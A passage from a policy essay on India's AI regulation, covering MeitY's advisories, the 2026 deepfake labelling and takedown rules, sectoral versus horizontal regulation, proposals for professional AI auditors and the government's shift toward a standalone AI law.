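They mostly agree that the drafting was poor. Nachiappan also complained that the first advisory did not identify its targets, define its terms or refer to a law that would set out everyone's responsibilities. The second version did not fix these faults, so companies still had to guess which models were unreliable and whether they counted as platforms, though a wrong guess now had much milder consequences.

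MeitY deserves credit for quickly correcting its worst mistake. But startups objected as soon as they saw the text, so a short consultation would probably have caught the mistake. The government had told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate AI, and Mohanty and Sahu write that the sudden advisory "jolted the industry". Rapid changes like these make it harder for a company planning a launch to know what the rules will be next month.

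In a later notice on removing prohibited content, MeitY said it was building on its December 2023 advisory and the revised advisory of 15 March 2024, according to Mondaq's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal of Prohibited Content from Platforms*.

### Labels become binding

MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules in October 2025, notified the final version on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force ten days later. The 2024 labelling advice was not binding, but a company that ignores the amended Rules can lose safe harbour.

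The amendments introduce the term "synthetically generated information". Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers audio, images and video created or altered by computer. The material must appear real and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for the real thing. Routine editing, good-faith documents and accessibility tools such as translation are exempt, as long as they do not materially change the content or create false records.

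The labelling rules do not cover AI-generated text, so Gemini's answer about Modi would not need a label. Nandi identifies two problems, deepfakes and foreign models' answers about India. MeitY wrote binding AI rules for deepfakes and left the models' answers to the general law on unlawful content. It left the advisory's clauses on bias and unreliable models out of the amendments.

Companies whose tools can create or spread synthetic content must take technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, such as child abuse images, forged documents or deceptive portrayals of real people. They must label lawful synthetic content prominently. Where feasible, they must also embed permanent data about where a file came from, with a unique identifier for the system that made or altered it. Nobody may remove the label or the data.

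Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India have to ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label the content. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled or unlawful synthetic content through has failed in its due diligence.

MeitY also shortened the deadlines for removing content, whether or not AI was involved. Intermediaries now have three hours to obey a court order or government notice, down from 36. They have two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints about intimate images and impersonation, and seven days instead of 15 for ordinary complaints.

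### Arguments for and against the 2026 rules

LiveLaw's *Deepfakes & Deception* defends labels because they inform viewers in advance, while punishment comes too late, after a convincing fake has done damage that began before anyone could prove it was fake. Indian courts have dealt with such videos. Goel (2026), in *The Rising Tide Of Deepfakes In India*, describes some in which the cardiologist Naresh Trehan appeared to promote supposed cures, and others in which the entrepreneur Ankur Warikoo seemed to endorse fraudulent stock tips. In the Trehan case, the Delhi High Court gave intermediaries 36 hours to remove the videos, a long time for false medical advice to circulate.

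Labels do less against people like the makers of those videos, who are unlikely to declare their work as synthetic. The rules therefore depend on platforms to detect it. *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, criticises the rules for this. WITNESS tested detection tools and found that they gave inconsistent results across file types and contexts. A platform could label genuine footage of police violence as synthetic and miss a skilful fake. The rules give the person who posted the footage no way to contest the mistake. Nandi had argued five months earlier that technical approaches to governance need standardised methods and skilled people to give them legitimacy, but MeitY set no such standard for detection.

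Better provenance data would reduce the need for detection, but WITNESS argues that MeitY chose the wrong kind. The identifier shows which company's system handled a file but not what the AI did to it, so an interview that a reporter used AI only to translate gets much the same mark as a forgery. MeitY did not require an open standard such as C2PA, which records each edit in a form that other platforms can read.

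The rules also put most of the work on platforms that host content. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* objects that companies building the generators have no matching duty to embed provenance data. WITNESS thinks the phrase about offering a "computer resource" may be broad enough to include developers, but expects the duty to fall on platforms in practice. MeitY has still not settled whether a model's developer is an intermediary, two years after the Gemini dispute.

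Critics also say the three-hour limit weakens the protection that the Supreme Court gave platforms in *Shreya Singhal*. MeitY formally kept to that ruling, because the three hours start only with an order or notice. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) argues that the deadline is so short that it changes how the system works in practice. A platform can hardly take legal advice in that time, let alone contest an order. The number of officials who can send notices makes this worse. In October 2025 the government formalised Sahyog, a portal through which many agencies and state governments can order removals with little transparency, according to Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026).

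WITNESS accepts very short deadlines for child abuse material and intimate images, where every view adds to the harm, but objects to applying the same three-hour deadline to alleged defamation. Platforms also have an incentive to remove too much. MeitY confirmed that they keep safe harbour when they take down synthetic content, but they may lose it if they leave up a video they should have removed. Satire and political parody are at particular risk because the exemption for "routine or good-faith" editing is too vague to rely on, according to Policy Circle's *Deepfake regulation must not chill free speech*.

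In response to some objections, MeitY narrowed the rules to audio and visual content, added the exemptions for routine work and dropped a requirement that labels cover at least 10 percent of an image. But it also added provisions that were not in the October draft, so nobody could comment on them. One requires companies to block synthetic content that breaks any Indian law. Another lets a platform reveal a user's identity to someone who claims to be a victim, without warning the user first.

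### The draft on continuous labels

MeitY proposed further amendments on 30 March 2026. On 21 April it added a proposal that labels stay visible for as long as the synthetic content runs, and it took comments until 7 May. This would help people who start a video halfway through and miss a label shown only at the beginning, but it would not help with unlabelled fakes. In mid-July, The Hitavada's *AI-GENERATED DEEPFAKES ERODING SOCIAL TRUST* still described continuous labelling as a proposal, and MeitY does not appear to have notified it since.

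## One AI law or existing laws and sectoral regulators

MeitY made labels binding by amending its rules for internet intermediaries. India could keep adapting existing laws in this way, or Parliament could pass a single AI law. A single law would be horizontal regulation, which applies one set of rules to every sector, as the European Union's AI Act does. Under sectoral regulation, each sector's regulator makes rules for the AI that firms in that sector use.

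### A loan application under each approach

Suppose a bank uses AI software to decide on small business loans. The software rejects a loan application from a woman who owns a tailoring shop, and nobody at the bank can tell her why.

The EU AI Act treats software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy as high-risk. Its developer has to manage the risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. A bank that uses the software also has duties, such as monitoring it. Developers of software that ranks job applicants or marks exams have much the same duties as the developer of credit software, because one Act covers all these uses.

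In India, several bodies could be involved in her case. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises the lender. Its 2022 guidelines on digital lending require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The Data Protection Board is meant to investigate misuse of personal data, and the consumer protection authority can act against misleading claims about AI. It is less clear which body would handle discrimination. The Guidelines list four statutes that could apply to a biased hiring tool but do not cover biased lending, so the shop owner would depend mainly on the RBI.

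The RBI understands lending and can examine a bank's records. But it supervises the bank, not the software company, which might sell the same scores to landlords. A horizontal law would reach the developer directly, but its duties would have to make sense for loans, exams and X-rays alike. A country can also combine the two approaches by having existing regulators enforce a single law. The EU, for example, leaves financial supervisors to enforce the AI Act in banks.

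### The Digital India Act

MeitY considered some general rules for AI in its plan for a Digital India Act. In *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), slides for a meeting in Bengaluru that March, it argued that the Information Technology Act 2000 was out of date. Parliament had passed that law before social media existed, largely to recognise electronic records, transactions and signatures in law.

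Mohanty and Sahu (2024) point out in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* that the outline included the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". MeitY proposed to define these systems and set legal and quality-testing requirements for them. It had not yet written the definition, so it was unclear whether the bank's loan software would have counted as high-risk.

Mohanty and Sahu report that by late 2024 MeitY was considering amending the 2000 Act instead, because that would take less time. Singh (2025) reports in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* that the Digital India Act was still stalled in December 2025. Ministers and officials who called for legislation in 2026 spoke of a new AI law, and the Digital India Act appears dormant. Nandi does not discuss it in her September 2025 brief.

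### The alternative in Nandi's brief

Nandi's brief describes a different route, taken from the subcommittee report of January 2025. She calls that report the "2025 governance guidelines", which is easy to confuse with the framework MeitY released in November. In Nandi's reading, the subcommittee wanted to use existing laws "rather than implementing a single overarching law". She neither objects to this nor argues against an AI law. She adds that existing laws "will need to be rationalized" before they can apply to AI.

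The subcommittee wanted regulators to follow an AI system from development through deployment to wider use, and to consider everyone involved, from the people whose data it uses to the people who use the product. This approach suits the loan case, where the developer may have trained the software on biased records or the bank may have set a cut-off that excludes most small shops. A regulator who looks only at the finished product could miss either cause.

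The subcommittee also recommended a techno-legal approach, in which technical tools help enforce legal duties. Nandi compares this with India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data that already have consent and authentication built in. One of these, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, attaches a digital consent token to data that a person agrees to share. A bank's software could use the token to check that the shop owner had allowed access to her account records.

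Such a tool can enforce a rule that software can check, such as "no consent, no data", but it cannot determine whether the refusal was fair. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* consider using the same architecture for training AI models, but accept that it would do little about a model's effects after training. They also warn that privacy tools can make models perform worse.

For coordination, the subcommittee proposed a database of AI incidents and an interministerial committee with a technical secretariat. Nandi wants more institutional capacity in the central government and the states, and suggests the committee as one way to build it.

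The November *India AI Governance Guidelines* describe the database in more detail. Regulators and other authorised bodies would run local databases in a common format, and a national system would collect data from them. Companies could report confidentially and without the threat of penalties. That should encourage a bank to admit that its software had failed, but it can only report failures it has noticed. The shop owner could report too, though she could learn little from one refusal about how the software treats women in general. The database would help most if someone were already testing the software.

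### What the regulators have done

Nandi gives three examples of sectoral regulators working on AI. The RBI appointed a committee on responsible AI in finance, which reported in August 2025. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, issued a circular in 2019 that requires market institutions to report on the AI tools they offer or use. In a 2024 consultation paper, SEBI proposed making the firms it regulates responsible for their use of AI, particularly when they base decisions on AI output. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has looked at how AI can detect financial fraud and stop unregistered telemarketers.

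The TRAI example is the weakest evidence for sectoral regulation, because it is about using AI to police telecoms rather than regulating AI itself. SEBI's consultation paper is more relevant, because if a broker is responsible for whatever its software does, an investor need not prove which company in the supply chain caused the fault.

The RBI committee went into the most detail. It recommended that each lender's board approve an AI policy covering oversight of suppliers, and that lenders report AI failures, including bias and decisions they cannot explain, under a tiered system. These measures would help the shop owner, and the duty to oversee suppliers would give the RBI some indirect influence over the software company. But the RBI would first have to turn the recommendations into rules.

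The committee also asked for a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off errors. That is reasonable when a bank has taken care and one customer gets a strange result. It is riskier when one software fault affects every applicant, because the bank may count thousands of refusals as a single error.

### A profession of AI auditors

Nandi's most distinctive proposal is to turn AI governance into a profession, which she calls an "overlooked" part of the subcommittee's plan. If India relies on existing laws, someone has to work out what they require of an AI system, and technical tools need skilled people and standard methods. Nandi therefore asks for audits and the mechanisms to carry them out, standards for auditing and risk management, and a definition of auditors' legal liability.

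Nandi had already criticised hired auditors in her paper on audits, and liability would give them a reason to be careful. An auditor who approved the bank's loan software without testing it could have to pay for the harm. But Nandi does not say to whom auditors would be liable. A duty only to the bank, which hires the auditor, would not help the shop owner harmed by a bad audit.

Nandi suggests starting with a combination of India's voluntary standard, Fairness Assessment and Rating of AI Systems (TEC 57050:2023), and relevant international criteria such as ISO 42001. The Indian standard comes from the telecom department's Telecommunication Engineering Centre. Under it, an assessor judges the level of bias risk, sets thresholds for measures of fairness, and then tests the system against them.

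ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibility, assessed risks and kept reviewing its systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted ISO 42001, and the *India AI Governance Guidelines* list it among 26 published standards.

The telecom centre's method and ISO 42001 would work well together, because a company with excellent procedures can still have a biased model, and a company with a fair model may fail to check it after an update. At the bank, the telecom centre's method could show whether the software treats women differently, and ISO 42001 could show whether anyone would notice and correct it.

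Neither standard can settle what fairness requires. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 600 of the men and 400 of the women would repay. Software that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. Because it makes no errors, it would pass a test that compares error rates, but it would fail one that requires equal approval rates. An auditor can run both tests, but a legislator or regulator has to decide which one the bank must pass. Otherwise, auditors will reach different verdicts on the same software.

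### Can voluntary standards support it?

Voluntary standards can create work for auditors. Companies already pay for certificates in quality management and information security because their customers ask for them, and the same could happen with AI. Common standards would also give universities something definite to teach.

They do less to protect the auditor's independence. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can limit what the auditor sees, and can withhold a bad report unless someone requires publication. For financial audits in India, by contrast, company law requires companies to have an auditor, and a separate statute governs who may practise as a chartered accountant. Without such a law, an AI auditor would owe duties mostly under a client contract that the shop owner has not signed.

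India would not necessarily need a general AI law to fix this. The RBI could require banks to commission audits of loan software, name the standard and receive the reports. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* already expect the digital lending rules to include fairness audits. Financial firms could thus become the new profession's first steady clients. A general law would be more useful for hiring software, since employers in most industries have no equivalent of the RBI.

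Nandi does not choose between these routes, though her reference to "mandated" compliance mechanisms suggests that she wants more than purely voluntary standards.

### Why the drafters did not propose a law

MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the subcommittee report and set up a drafting committee in July 2025 to review them. The committee's work became the November framework, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Based on its assessment of the risks, the committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", and it gave several reasons.

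Existing laws apply to many harms from AI. For example, the criminal code and the IT Act cover impersonation by deepfake, and the data protection law covers the use of personal data without consent to train a model. The committee preferred to regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying technology. It also wanted to avoid burdens such as licences and mandatory approvals unless they proved necessary, and to keep the rules easy to change.

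The committee did not think existing laws were sufficient as they stood. It wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act to clarify how the law classifies AI developers and who is liable, since safe harbour does not seem to fit systems that generate content. It also called for a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. That example supports the sectoral approach, since a health regulator would be more likely to notice the problem than someone drafting a general AI law.

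This position had support outside the government. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars in 2024 and found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. One scholar feared that such a law would lack nuance. But the academics thought existing laws were poorly equipped for new risks, and some lawyers wanted a separate law to deal with unintended harm. The interviewees therefore supported waiting more than ruling a law out. Mohanty later sat on the drafting committee, so his findings and the committee's conclusion are not fully independent.

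The committee's case depends on enforcement, which it acknowledged must be "predictable and timely". Relevant laws do little for the shop owner if no regulator enforces them. In its February 2026 summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the government also conceded that voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that it is not clear enough how developers, deployers and users should share liability.

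### How far the framework follows Nandi

The November framework and Nandi's brief overlap on existing laws, technical tools, a coordinating body and common standards, but most of these ideas come from the subcommittee report that both used. The framework cites her brief to support a passage on open questions in data protection, but not for her proposal for auditors.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list audits as a voluntary measure. A company may audit itself or hire an outsider, and the audit leads to a certification mark. Incentives include public recognition, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes. The guidelines propose that the IndiaAI Safety Institute develop draft standards and testing methods, which an auditing profession could use, but they do not propose qualifications for auditors or rules on their liability. A bank could assess its own loan software and advertise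 the certificate, which is close to the problem Nandi identified in her earlier paper.

The drafters allow for some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, with sectoral regulators enforcing them. Audits would be a good measure to make mandatory in finance and health, where the drafters already expect high-risk uses to need additional safeguards.

### The regulators' missing seats

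The drafters wanted a small AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy. They suggested that its members include the RBI, SEBI, TRAI, the competition authority, the Data Protection Board and several ministries.

MeitY announced a somewhat different body, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), on 13 April 2026. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, and its members include the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog and senior civil servants. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the government left out the sectoral regulators, which led critics to question how comprehensive the arrangement was. The group is to coordinate policy, study the effects of AI on jobs and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

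IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* presents the government's group as a way to align policy across sectors while each regulator keeps responsibility for its own domain. This approach has some merit because the RBI does not need a seat on the group to write rules for banks, and a regulator that sits on a minister's committee may find it harder to act independently.

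Still, the group's terms of reference include coordinating policy across sectoral regulators, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. It will be harder to coordinate regulators that are not members of the group. The RBI would know from its inspections whether loan software was failing, and the group would need that information to decide whether lenders should "deploy" it or "defer". Industry has more direct access to the group. Nadkarni notes that the expert committee advising it includes representatives of three industry associations, as well as academics.

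The arrangement also meets only part of Nandi's request for capacity in both central and state governments. All the members Nadkarni names come from the central government, although state governments run many of the schools, hospitals and welfare schemes that use AI.

### From existing laws to a new one

Singh reports that the IT Secretary, S. Krishnan, was still saying in December 2025 that the government would use existing laws and was unlikely to introduce a standalone AI law. But in late April 2026, two weeks after MeitY announced the AIGEG, senior officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, Aryan (2026) reports in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. The framework would apply to every company offering AI in India, including developers of language models. One official argued that the rules for internet companies did not meet the challenges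 of AI.

Vaishnaw called for a new law in June, reversing MeitY's earlier position (Azdhan, 2026, *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*). In July Krishnan said existing provisions had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but the time had "probably" come for separate legislation (The Pioneer, 2026, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*). The November framework had listed new laws among its long-term steps. The government reached that step in less than a year, before showing what amended laws and better enforcement could do.

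A new law could work alongside the rest of the framework. When Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper in October, he said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a techno-legal approach (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). The law could set duties for developers in every sector and leave the RBI to apply them to banks. It could also require audits and specify whom an auditor must compensate, neither of which voluntary standards can do. MeitY's position on these points will remain unclear until the consultation paper appears.
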